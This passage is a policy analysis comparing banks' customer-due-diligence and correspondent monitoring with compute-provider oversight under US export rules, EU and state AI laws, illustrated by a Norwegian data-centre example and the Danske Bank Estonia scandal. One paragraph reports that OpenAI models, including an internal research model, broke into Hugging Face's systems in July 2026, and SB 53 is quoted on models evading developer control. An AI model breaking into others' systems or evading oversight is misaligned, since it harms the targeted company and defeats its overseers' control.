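The restricted users are companies headquartered in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the Bureau's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. To apply the test, a provider traces a customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent and checks where that parent is headquartered. The developer in the Norwegian case is restricted because its parent is in Shenzhen, and it would still be restricted if there were an Irish subsidiary and a Cayman holding company in between.

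Banks look for a customer's beneficial owner, a natural person, rather than its headquarters. A headquarters is easier to find than a person who is hiding, but it is also easier to change, because a company can move its head office to another country without changing owners. The rule partly accounts for this, since providers are also expected to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. A provider would therefore be expected to look for a 30% Chinese shareholder behind a company headquartered in Singapore, but finding one would not necessarily mean that a licence is required.

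The requirement covers data centres that provide access directly or indirectly, and computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted company, so it applies even with the Dublin firm in the chain. The word "for" seems to also cover a contractor who trains a model on the Shenzhen company's behalf and sends over the finished file, without anyone from the company ever logging in.

Export law counts people as having **"knowledge"** of something if they are aware that it is highly probable, and regulators can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort not to find out. The Norwegian case therefore depends on what the American company has seen. If the Dublin firm mentions the developer in an email, the company knows. If the Dublin firm says nothing but a business in Shenzhen pays its invoices and its support requests arrive in Chinese, the company probably ought to ask, and could be in trouble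 if it decides not to. If the Dublin firm has prepared a convincing story and nothing contradicts it, the American company probably does not know, but the Dublin firm does and may need a licence itself.

Access to computing power becomes significant above 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the Norwegian block would be about 21 times the threshold if it consisted of H100s.

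Egan and Heim's threshold would have counted the operations a customer performed, while this one counts the capacity a customer can use. Renting 1,000 H100s for a weekend therefore exceeds the capacity threshold, but renting 700 for several years does not. This is simpler for providers because they don't have to work out whether a customer is training a model or running one.

**Linked data centres.** Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts networked data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether the rule will combine their sites, and whether to keep customers with Chinese parents on separate machines.

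A developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies and train one model across all of them. The developer's own network traffic might link the sites, but none of the five companies would be well placed to notice.

It is somewhat unclear whose use counts. The Bureau's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and an aggregate. If three unrelated Chinese-owned customers each rent 300 H100s in one building, their combined use exceeds the threshold even though each customer is well below it. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how use is added up as key subjects for comments to the agency.

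**Later changes of use.** Export law treats a change in a controlled item's use or user as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. This is how the rule covers leases that begin long after the chips arrive. If the Norwegian data centre opens with European customers and the Dublin firm brings in the developer two years later, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a licence at that point. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if that party had no part in the original purchase.

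A provider therefore has to continue its checks after the chips are delivered. Correspondent banks also have to keep monitoring an account after opening it, but they receive a new message to review with every payment. A provider may get no new document when its lessee replaces one user with another.

Export controls can also cover foreign-built servers. The law often exempts foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster says that companies cannot use this exemption if there is knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain.

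A data centre that already supplied significant computing power to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so even a provider that applies promptly depends on how fast Commerce works. Commerce will decide case by case, and it will have about four weeks between the close of comments on 19 January and the deadline.

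Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, don't need a licence because Commerce considers them less of a threat. This exemption is the only case in which a provider needs to know what the chips are computing. A developer that wanted to train something else would have a reason to call it a recommender, and an indirect customer could make that claim through a reseller that couldn't check it.

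The rule also covers only foreign data centres, since a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported. If the American company moved the Dublin firm's lease from Norway to Ohio, the rule would apparently no longer apply, even though the developer and the kind of chip would be the same. The 2024 proposal would have covered the Ohio lease, because its duties applied to American providers.

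### The intermediary or everyone behind it?

Banks can usually say where their routine checks end, at least on paper. The schemes for compute end in different places:

| | Whom the provider checks | What it must learn about indirect customers | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF standard for banks | The respondent and its controls | Details when a transaction stands out; more for payable-through accounts | The authorities, if suspicion remains |
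| Egan and Heim's proposal | Customers above a compute threshold | Left to resellers, if the law covers them | The government, if a customer fits a high-risk profile |
| January 2024 proposal | Foreign customers, and foreign resellers' identification programmes | Names, for very large training runs | Commerce |
| May 2025 guidance | Customers in transactions with warning signs | Whether a model is for a restricted company and a military purpose | Commerce, through a licence application |
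| January 2026 conditions for chips to China | The company receiving the chips | Names of remote users tied to eight places | Commerce, with the application |
| Remote access rule | Customers and whoever owns or controls them | Whether a restricted company has significant access | Commerce, through a licence application |

The due diligence in the remote access rule does not match its licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to investigate their customers and those customers' owners. The American company could do all this for the Dublin firm, find two Irish shareholders, and have a complete file. But the licence requirement depends on whether a restricted company gets access indirectly. To learn that, the American company would also have to trace who rents compute from the Dublin firm and from that firm's customers.

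A similar mismatch led banks to believe they had to know their customers' customers (KYCC). The knowledge standard should at least protect a provider that was honestly deceived, which sanctions law does not always do for banks. But a provider cannot be sure in advance how much it must ask before its ignorance counts as honest. Commerce could settle this when it revises the rule, as the FATF tried to do for banks in 2015. Ideally, the revised rule would say what a lessee must certify about its users and when the provider must look further.

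The rule also collects less information for the government than the 2024 proposal would have. Commerce learns about a restricted customer when somebody applies for a licence to serve it. A provider that has doubts about a lessee can comply by refusing the business without reporting it, and the lessee can then try another provider. A bank in that position would often file a suspicious activity report.

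As a check on dangerous training runs in general, the rule's biggest limitation is that it depends on where a company is based. A developer headquartered in London or Dubai could train a model with any capabilities on the Norwegian chips, and section 744.24 would not require anyone to ask about it. The 2024 proposal would at least have required a report on a very large run by any foreign developer.

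### Objections and answers

Some technology companies resisted KYC, but Egan and Heim note that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called for it. Large cloud providers, however, already have compliance departments and may find such duties easier than their smaller competitors do.

Cost was a common complaint about the 2024 proposal. Trade groups for cloud and hosting companies said it would heavily burden ordinary services and push foreign customers towards non-American providers. The proposal tried to address this by letting Commerce exempt companies with an approved abuse-prevention programme from the identification duties. A compute threshold would have been a better solution. Heim and colleagues expected their own measures to affect only customers whose work cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

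The remote access rule has a much lower threshold than that. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month. Most university groups rent far less, but an ordinary AI start-up might rent more. The burden also falls on companies without Chinese parents, because a provider has to ask about a customer's ownership before it can tell whether the rule applies.

The concern about foreign competitors has less force now. Under the 2024 proposal, a customer could have avoided oversight by moving from an American provider to a French one. The remote access rule applies to American chips in any country, so the French provider would need a licence too. The customer would have to use chips that the rule does not cover or find a provider willing to break it. Heim and colleagues argued that many governments would need to take part in oversight to keep AI work from moving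 to laxer countries. Control over the chips gives the United States a partial substitute for other governments' agreement.

Privacy is harder to resolve. Egan and Heim argue that a provider already knows how much compute each customer uses, so monitoring the amount does not require sacrificing privacy. Heim and colleagues make a similar argument. This is a good answer for direct customers but less convincing for indirect ones, because a provider usually does not know their names or who owns them and would have to start collecting that information.

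A reseller also has a commercial reason to withhold its customer list, which may be the most valuable thing it owns. The provider asking for the list often sells the same service and could win the reseller's biggest customers with a cheaper direct offer. Correspondents and respondents can also compete, but the FATF's approach lets respondents keep nearly all their files to themselves. The 2024 proposal gave resellers much the same protection, except for customers with very large training runs.

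Providers also have a complaint about fairness, because they bought chips and signed leases when the government's published view was that export controls did not cover cloud computing. Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains significant but contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served companies with Chinese headquarters. A provider would also have had reason to object in November if it had relied in June on the more reassuring guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in May. The Bureau reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply companies with Chinese parents, but said that genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using chips.

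### Duties in other countries

In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were trying to impose new reporting duties on AI firms and compute providers. Most of the resulting law applies to developers.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the model's developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The Act does not require the company that rented out the chips to identify the developer. If the developer fails to notify the Commission, there is no report from the data centre to reveal the omission. Britain has mostly relied on voluntary agreements with the leading developers, and places no similar duty on the companies that supply their chips.

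Since July 2025, Malaysia has required 30 days' notice before anyone exports or transships advanced American AI chips. This could help trace hardware that leaves the country, but it does not apply when a foreign developer logs in to a Malaysian data centre, because no hardware moves. Chinese cloud companies make customers register under their real names, in keeping with China's wider rules on internet use, but this establishes only who opened the account.

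India has gone furthest in requiring providers to collect information about all their customers. In April 2022 its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record each customer's validated name, address, ownership, period of hire and purpose, and to keep the records for at least five years. This is a large part of what a bank collects, and the order applies however little compute a customer uses. But it covers only the provider's own customers, so the records would show the Dublin firm and whatever purpose it stated, such as "resale", but not the firm's customers.

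ExpressVPN, which sells private connections and promises not to record what its users do, responded to the Indian order by removing its servers from India in June 2022. It continued to serve Indian customers from Singapore and Britain, and the Indian authorities got no records from it.

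## What the provider is told to look for

Rules also differ, for both banks and compute providers, in what a check is supposed to find. Some target particular parties, such as people on a sanctions list or companies headquartered in a restricted country. Some target activity above a set size, such as a cash deposit over a fixed sum or a training run over a certain number of FLOP. Others target a purpose, such as laundering money or building a dangerous model.

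### Party, size and purpose

Parties are the easiest thing for a bank to look for. Its software compares the names in a payment with a published list, and if one matches, the law specifies what the bank must do next. Matching can be hard because spellings vary and owners hide behind companies, but the bank doesn't have to judge what the payment is for.

The remote access rule gives compute providers a target of this kind, since it depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Shortly before the US executive order of October 2023, the technology blog Interconnected argued that oversight should be triggered by a customer's identity rather than the amount of compute used. It reasoned that an American regulator would want to know if a terrorist group ran even a tiny workload on rented chips, and that the falling cost of training would keep making any compute threshold outdated.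 The blog also called for an automatic report whenever an unfamiliar new customer started using AI chips, which would presumably cover most start-ups.

Size is a little harder to check. US banks must report a customer's cash transactions when they total more than $10,000 in a day, even if nothing seems suspicious, so they have to add up deposits made at different branches. Egan and Heim recount that some customers began splitting their deposits to stay under the limit. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in itself. Egan and Heim warn that AI developers could do the same by dividing a large project into smaller ones.

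Purpose is the hardest thing to detect. Money laundering means handling the proceeds of crime in a way that disguises their source. The importer's unexpected $900,000 payment might be laundering, or he might have bought an unusually large machine, and the payment message would look the same either way. It is laundering only if the money came from a crime, which would have happened elsewhere and of which the bank has no evidence. Banks therefore have to report conduct they cannot explain, without having to prove a crime.

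Even so, their compliance staff can consult US law's list of crimes whose proceeds are illegal to launder, including drug trafficking, fraud and bribery, and can study examples of laundering from decades of prosecutions. A provider looking for dangerous training runs would have no such list or examples, because no law defines a dangerous run. A launderer usually knows that the money is dirty, but Egan and Heim point out that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict, so a developer may discover them only by testing the model.

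When customers are indirect, a compute provider can more easily apply a rule based on size, which it already knows, than one based on nationality, which is the fact it is least likely to have. The American company in the Norwegian example knows how many chips it has leased out and for how long, but it doesn't have the developer's name. In banking, by contrast, the importer's name travels with the payment to New York, but only the local bank that takes his cash can count it.

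Proposals often mix the targets. Egan and Heim's list of possible "high-risk" signs includes sanctions listings, senior managers affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, unclear funding, and requests for far more compute than today's leading models typically need. These are reasonable things to ask about, but none describes a dangerous model. A provider using the list would mostly find foreign connections and very large orders.

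### What the laws define

The EU's AI Act only presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model. The developer of either kind of model has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

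California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). The law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its developer must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

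New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's definition but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also gives responsibility to an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor. Large developers must file a statement with this office, and privately held ones must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more. Bank supervisors ordinarily require this kind of ownership disclosure, and it is the closest requirement to KYC in any of these laws.

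The earlier version that the New York State Senate published had a second test, a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. The amended definition has neither. Both states' laws could face a federal challenge because a December 2025 presidential order directed agencies to contest state AI laws that interfere with a light national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

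None of the three laws places a duty on the company that rents out the chips. The EU law's duties on "providers" apply to model developers. Two earlier American measures included duties for companies that rent out chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Executive Order 14110 required reports from cloud companies with clusters that had fast internal networks and exceeded 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100s. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill.

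SB 53 comes closest to defining danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

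This definition would be of little use to a provider. It describes what a model might do once it exists, which nobody can learn from a lease. It also applies only to frontier models, so a model trained on 5×10^25 operations that helped someone make a nerve agent would not pose a "catastrophic risk" under the Act. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage such a risk and penalises them for lying about it, but it does not forbid anyone from training a model that poses one.

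EU law bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, but none of them is a training run. It is also disputed whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models are exempt. She raises the question because OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

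### Can size stand in for danger?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Compute is a fairly good compromise. Performance improves predictably as developers use more compute, and Heim and colleagues observed that the most notable models tend to use the most. Counting operations doesn't require access to anyone's code or data. A high threshold also exempts nearly all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for 10^26 operations because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

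Training becomes more efficient over time, so the same capability needs less compute every year. Heim and colleagues partly answer this objection to compute thresholds. If more compute still produces a better model, the developers with the most compute will still have the most capable models, and a threshold that rises with the frontier will continue to identify them.

That works if the worry is about whoever is ahead. It doesn't work if the worry is about a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, because a model that can do this stays dangerous after ten better models have come out. Suppose that the compute needed for some ability falls to a third of its previous level each year:

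compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ 3^*t*

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 4×10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. A developer could complete that training run in about three and a half months on 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. A single threshold can't account for both trends, because the growth of frontier runs is a reason to raise it and efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

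Some risky models need little compute. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins better than human experts and was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations. AlphaFold 2 isn't a weapon, but a harmful specialised model could need just as little compute. Egan and Heim say that some specialised models had already raised concerns about biochemical weapons by 2023. They didn't want a threshold low enough to include such models because it would bring in too much information to be useful.

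General-purpose models can also reach frontier capability below the compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to do this, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of other models, expand a trained model instead of starting again, or let the finished model do much more computation for each answer. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10^26 threshold. But *Beyond Training* found that none of the regimes it compared attaches any duty to inference, the computation a model does when it answers.

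An Anthropic disclosure relayed by backslashN is the most awkward evidence for the compute threshold. It indicates that most of the company's recent frontier models were trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, those models are not "frontier models" under California or New York law. The laws would still apply to Anthropic if its largest models exceeded the threshold, and it could choose to report on the others. But a less open developer with equally good models might not have to report anything to either state.

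Researchers don't agree on a threshold either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. One would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. The strictest would also cap further training at 10^23 FLOP and regulate clusters as small as 16 H100s. The proposals' different aims explain some of the thousandfold gap between the bans, but the gap also suggests that nobody can yet calculate the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

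Legislators who set a numerical threshold have to keep it up to date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) praises the AI Act for letting the Commission update the threshold without a full parliamentary vote. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

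*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for an effective training threshold: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must be harmless. The first is still mostly true of the very largest runs, though developers may learn to spread a run over many small clusters. The second already looks doubtful. Size therefore helps a provider choose which customers to examine more closely, but it is a poor reason to clear the rest. It is probably least useful for indirect customers, because the biggest developers rent openly, while someone who hides behind a reseller to copy last year's capabilities may need far fewer chips. A sanctioned company trying to keep up with the leaders would still need thousands of chips.

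### What a provider could report

Banking offers a model for reporting size without judging danger. When someone deposits more than $10,000 in cash, the bank reports who made the deposit, how much it was and when, without alleging wrongdoing. Investigators decide whether the deposit matters.

A compute provider could do the same with chips and time. Egan and Heim note that the contract often fixes the total amount of compute in advance. The provider can then calculate the maximum FLOP the customer could perform if every chip ran at full speed for the whole lease.

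The block of 16,000 chips in Norway, if they are H100s, could do about 1.4×10^24 FLOP a day, enough to pass 10^25 in just over a week and 10^26 in 72 days. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, reaching those totals would take 18 days and six months. The provider would report the maximum when it signed the lease, and again if the customer added chips or extended the term. It doesn't need to know the true speed, or whether the chips are training a model or running one.

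The provider should not have to say whether a customer's model exceeds a legal threshold, because it often could not tell. California counts the original training run as well as later work toward its threshold, and the original run may have taken place years earlier on another company's machines. The provider can report only how much computation its own chips were available to do.

A useful report would contain:

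- the lessee's legal name and owners;
- the number and type of chips, where they are and how they are networked;
- the dates of the lease and the maximum FLOP;
- who the lessee says will use the chips and for what, or the fact that it refused to answer;
- any later change that contradicts the lessee's answers, such as a single user occupying chips that it had said were for hundreds of small firms.

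Only the last item calls for any judgement, and even there the provider reports a contradiction and leaves others to explain it.

The threshold for reporting could be lower than the one for regulating developers, because a report costs much less than a safety framework. If it were 10^25 FLOP, calculated at the chips' maximum speed, a customer would reach it by renting about 2.8 million H100-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. This threshold would exclude nearly all university groups. It would include many companies that only run models for their own customers, so most reports would not involve anything dangerous. It would also miss small specialised models, which governments would have to find some other way.

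Regulators could use these reports to check what developers tell them, which they currently struggle to do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical mechanism for verifying that developers report their compute accurately or disclose every run. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders that criticizes the Act's most demanding duties for relying on developers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. When California reviews the definitions in its law, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who the law covers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

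Suppose the Norwegian block had been on lease for two months and no developer had notified the Commission of a large model. The Commission could ask the Dublin firm to say who had been using the block. The explanation might be innocent, for instance that the chips had been running a shopping assistant the whole time.

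## How well banks detect hidden customers

A correspondent bank can notice a hidden customer when its software checks the names in a payment, or later, when the software compares that payment with others.

Banks screen names first, normally before the money moves. If a name in the payment message closely resembles one on a sanctions list, the bank holds the payment until someone has looked at it. Usually the name belongs to a different person. Screening finds only people and companies already on a list, so it won't find a company registered last month.

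Banks mostly monitor transactions after a payment has gone through. The bank writes rules that describe unusual behaviour, and its software raises an alert when payments fit one. A rule might flag a customer whose payments suddenly grow tenfold, or money that arrives and leaves within a day. The importer's $900,000 payment would trigger the first rule.

Correspondents have an extra difficulty because their direct customer is another bank. The regional bank sends the New York bank thousands of payments, and the software must collect all those that carry one importer's name before it can detect a change in his habits. If he starts using a second company, the software has no history to compare that company's payments with.

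An analyst reviews each alert and may question the respondent before the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. An American bank generally has 30 days to file after it detects the problem, and it must not tell the customer about the report. Filing a report does not reverse the payment or require the bank to close the account.

### Why most alerts are false

Illicit payments are rare, so even a very accurate system produces mostly false alerts. In a hypothetical example, a correspondent bank handles 10 million payments a year, of which 1 in 10,000 is illicit. If its system catches 90% of the illicit payments and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, it produces 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones.

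- Of 1,000 illicit payments, the system flags 900.
- Of 9,999,000 innocent payments, the system flags 99,990.
- The share of alerts that are real is 900 ÷ (900 + 99,990), or about 0.9%.

Analysts would have to review 111 false alerts for every real one. At 20 minutes each, reviewing all the alerts would keep about 20 people busy all year, and some of them would presumably close a few real alerts out of habit.

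Even catching every illicit payment would raise the share of alerts that are real only to 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%, but to do that a bank has to know which of its alerts were worth raising. Woodsome and Ramachandran (2018), in *Fixing AML*, thought that machine learning could reduce false alerts and find new laundering methods. They also said that banks needed more feedback from governments on the reports they file. Without that feedback, a bank has little data to train a system on.

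A compute provider would deal with leases, and there are far fewer of those. Suppose that 1,000 customers rent enough chips for a large training run and five are fronts for somebody else. With the same error rates, the provider would get about 14 alerts, four or five of them real. Two people could investigate them all properly. But nobody has measured how accurately a provider can spot a front, and the true error rates could be much worse.

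### Payments with the name left out

Neither kind of check works if the message leaves out the person behind the payment. Some banks have deliberately removed names, which investigators call stripping. Lloyds TSB admitted in January 2009 that its staff had for years removed references to Iran, Sudan and other sanctioned places from payment messages so that filters at American banks would not stop the payments.

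Other payments hid the customer without anyone tampering with a message. Before the format change of 2009, banks could send cover payments without giving the intermediaries the customer's details. If the importer's $900,000 had gone this way, the New York bank would have seen only a routine payment from one bank to another.

The 2009 format closed this gap for banks that fill it in honestly. FATF (2025) went further in June 2025 with its revision of Recommendation 16. The revised standard:

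- makes clear who in the chain must put the information into the message and make sure that it stays unchanged, and counts the chain as starting with the institution that takes the customer's instruction;
- standardises the information for peer-to-peer payments across borders above $1,000 or €1,000, which must carry a name, address and date of birth;
- requires financial institutions to use tools against fraud and error, such as checking the recipient's bank details;
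- keeps an exemption for card purchases of goods and services, with a clearer definition of what counts.

Institutions have until the end of 2030 to comply. CGAP's *The FATF’s Revised Travel Rule* points out that FATF changes typically take effect immediately.

The revision should make it harder for a bank to blame others in the chain for a missing name. It will do less about shell companies, because a message can give a shell company's correct name and registered address without showing who is paying. This was the larger problem in the best-documented failure of correspondent monitoring, at Danske Bank's branch in Estonia.

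### Danske Bank in Estonia

Danske, the largest bank in Denmark, bought the Finnish bank Sampo in 2007. The purchase included a small Estonian bank that did a lot of business with people and companies from outside Estonia. Danske later hired the law firm Bruun & Hjejle to investigate this business. The firm also advised Danske on other matters and did not call the investigation fully independent. Its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018) counted about 10,000 non-resident customers between 2007 and 2015. The most common countries were Russia, the United Kingdom and the British Virgin Islands.

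In any one year the non-residents were 2 to 4% of the branch's customers, but they accounted for about 40% of the value of its payments. In 2013 they brought in 99% of its profit before credit losses. About €200 billion flowed through their accounts over the nine years.

A small number of the branch's customers were also intermediaries, unregulated firms that sent money abroad for clients in Russia whom the branch could not identify. For a bank in New York, the person behind such a payment was the customer of a customer of its own customer. In a memorandum of October 2013, the branch admitted that it did not fully know who these clients were. An earlier draft had added that the arrangement could therefore be used for money laundering, but a member of the branch's management had those words removed.

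The branch was poorly equipped to notice anything wrong. It ran on its own computer system because Danske had dropped a plan to move it onto the group's system, as the move would have cost too much. The branch had no automatic monitoring, and the staff who looked after the non-resident customers also did most of the checks on their payments.

Danske's Estonian branch filed suspicious activity reports on 653 of the 10,000 customers. Estonia's financial intelligence unit, which receives such reports, made inquiries about 1,007 of the customers. When Danske's executive board discussed the reports in March 2010, it heard that the branch accounted for 30% of the Estonian total because Danske had higher standards than other banks in Estonia.

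### What New York saw

The non-resident customers dealt largely in dollars, so the branch needed accounts at American banks. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* describes the branch's dealings with three unnamed banks in New York. Danske accepted this description when it pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to defraud the banks. The first must be JPMorgan, since Danmarks Domstole's *Kendelse om edition*, a Danish court ruling about access to documents, refers to JPMorgan as the correspondent that asked to end the relationship in 2013. The second appears to be Deutsche Bank.

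In September 2008, JPMorgan staff visited Danske's branch in Tallinn and heard that, after JPMorgan queried a customer, the branch would advise that customer to split its business between two or three companies to avoid JPMorgan's monitoring. JPMorgan wrote that it was very concerned and asked the branch to stop. Managers from Danske's head office replied that JPMorgan had misunderstood, and that separate companies made a customer's business more transparent. They also said the branch would get automatic monitoring by the end of 2009, but it never did.

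A respondent bank could answer a correspondent's questions and still leave out important information. In December 2011, JPMorgan asked the branch about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with parties under US sanctions. The branch named the owner, which many respondents would not have done. But when JPMorgan asked whether it should know anything else about the company or its affiliates, the branch said no, although the owner had three other accounts there. Two months later, JPMorgan told the branch to stop sending the company's payments. The branch truthfully replied that the company no longer had an account, but the company had closed the account itself, and the owner kept using the other three.

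JPMorgan's staff thought the branch answered questions promptly but not always adequately. They classed it as high-risk because it had non-resident customers who caused many alerts, and the payments led to what the Department of Justice calls significant suspicious activity reporting. By June 2013 JPMorgan was pressing Danske's head office, and on 1 August the two banks agreed to close the account within 90 days. JPMorgan let Danske present the closure as Danske's own decision, to protect JPMorgan's relationship with the rest of the group.

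Danske had already started looking for a replacement. It told a third bank in New York that it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer providers, and did not mention JPMorgan's concerns. The third bank asked the right questions on its forms. The branch's head of anti-money-laundering answered that the branch had no high-risk customers and that it identified the people on whose behalf it made payments. The year before, he had co-written a memo about the branch's large share of high-risk customers.

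A compliance executive at Danske's head office was ready to vouch for the Estonian branch even though he knew it did not screen incoming payments against sanctions lists. He reasoned that the third bank's filters would reject any bad payments. But the third bank was relying on the branch's controls. In 2014 it cancelled a visit to Estonia after a reassuring meeting with Danske, and decided to look at a sample of payments instead.

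In May 2015 an officer at the third bank learned from the branch that Russians owned several shell companies whose payments he had found suspicious. He asked Danske to stop sending payments for any shell company. Danske did nothing for three months and then sent the third bank more of these payments, because the second bank was pulling out and Danske needed another bank to handle them.

| Correspondent | What it cleared | What it found suspicious | When it left |
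|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $34 billion for non-resident customers, 2011–2013 | Enough for significant reporting | Agreed in August 2013 |
| Deutsche Bank | More than $267 billion for the whole branch, 2007–2015 | 340 transactions and 87 accounts | October 2015 |
| Third bank | About $3.8 billion for non-resident customers, from October 2013 | Payments for shell companies | Danske closed the non-resident business in January 2016 |

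BloombergQuint's *Danske, Deutsche Ignored Estonia Risks in Lucrative Setup* and OCCRP's *Deutsche Bank Fined for Dealings with Epstein and Money Laundering Banks* report the figures for Deutsche Bank, which come from an order by New York's financial regulator. Deutsche Bank identified about one in 4,800 of the 1,638,844 transactions as suspicious. This ratio is a little unfair to the bank, because each of the 87 accounts could have been involved in many payments. But more than half of the money came from Russia and other former Soviet states, through a branch that JPMorgan had found alarming in 2008.

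Bruun & Hjejle expected that a large part of the non-resident payments were suspicious, so the rarity of illicit payments doesn't explain Deutsche Bank's poor detection. Nearly any rule applied to those payments would have produced real alerts, and a random sample would have been informative.

German prosecutors investigated Deutsche Bank over the payments and closed the case in 2020 for lack of evidence (Willkie, 2020). The Federal Reserve (2023) later found that the bank's internal controls relating to the branch had been deficient.

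JPMorgan did better because it judged the branch as a whole. It never identified most of the hidden customers, but it saw that the branch kept triggering alerts and giving unsatisfactory answers. This is probably the most useful lesson of the case for a compute provider, which may be able to tell that a reseller is unreliable long before it can identify the developer behind it. However, JPMorgan took almost five years to act on its first warning, and few training runs last more than a few months.

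### How the matter came out

On 27 December 2013, a senior employee of the branch told Danske that one customer had filed false accounts with Companies House, the British company register, and that somebody at the branch had then helped the customer file new accounts that were also false. He later named other customers. Some of the British entities he identified had moved millions of dollars while reporting no income.

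Anyone can look up a company in that register. In 2008 the branch told JPMorgan that it did not let customers use dormant British companies and accepted only companies that filed returns. JPMorgan had the names of British companies in its payment messages, so it could have checked this answer in an afternoon.

Danske's auditors went to Estonia in February 2014 and within days confirmed much of what the employee had said. One of them called the situation a "fire raging". Danske did not tell the authorities or its correspondents. It wound the business down slowly, and about $40 billion more passed through the United States between 2014 and 2016. Danske began investigating the old accounts only in 2017, after newspapers reported on them.

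Bruun & Hjejle's team then went through the customers again, starting with those who showed the most warning signs. By September 2018 it had examined about 6,200 and considered nearly all of them suspicious. It put each customer under the most relevant reason:

- about 3,500 shared an address, or something like a phone number or email address, with other suspicious customers;
- about 1,700 had payments that did not fit the revenue in their published accounts;
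- about 500 had links to laundering schemes that were already public;
- about 500 had other suspicious features or dealt with suspicious parties at other banks.

Even if all 653 customers whom the branch had reported were among the 6,200, it had reported only about one in ten. The investigators used a low standard for suspicion. They called a customer suspicious whenever they could not disprove a suspicion, and they did not establish that anyone had committed a crime. They had also picked the worst cases first, so the remaining customers may well look less suspicious.

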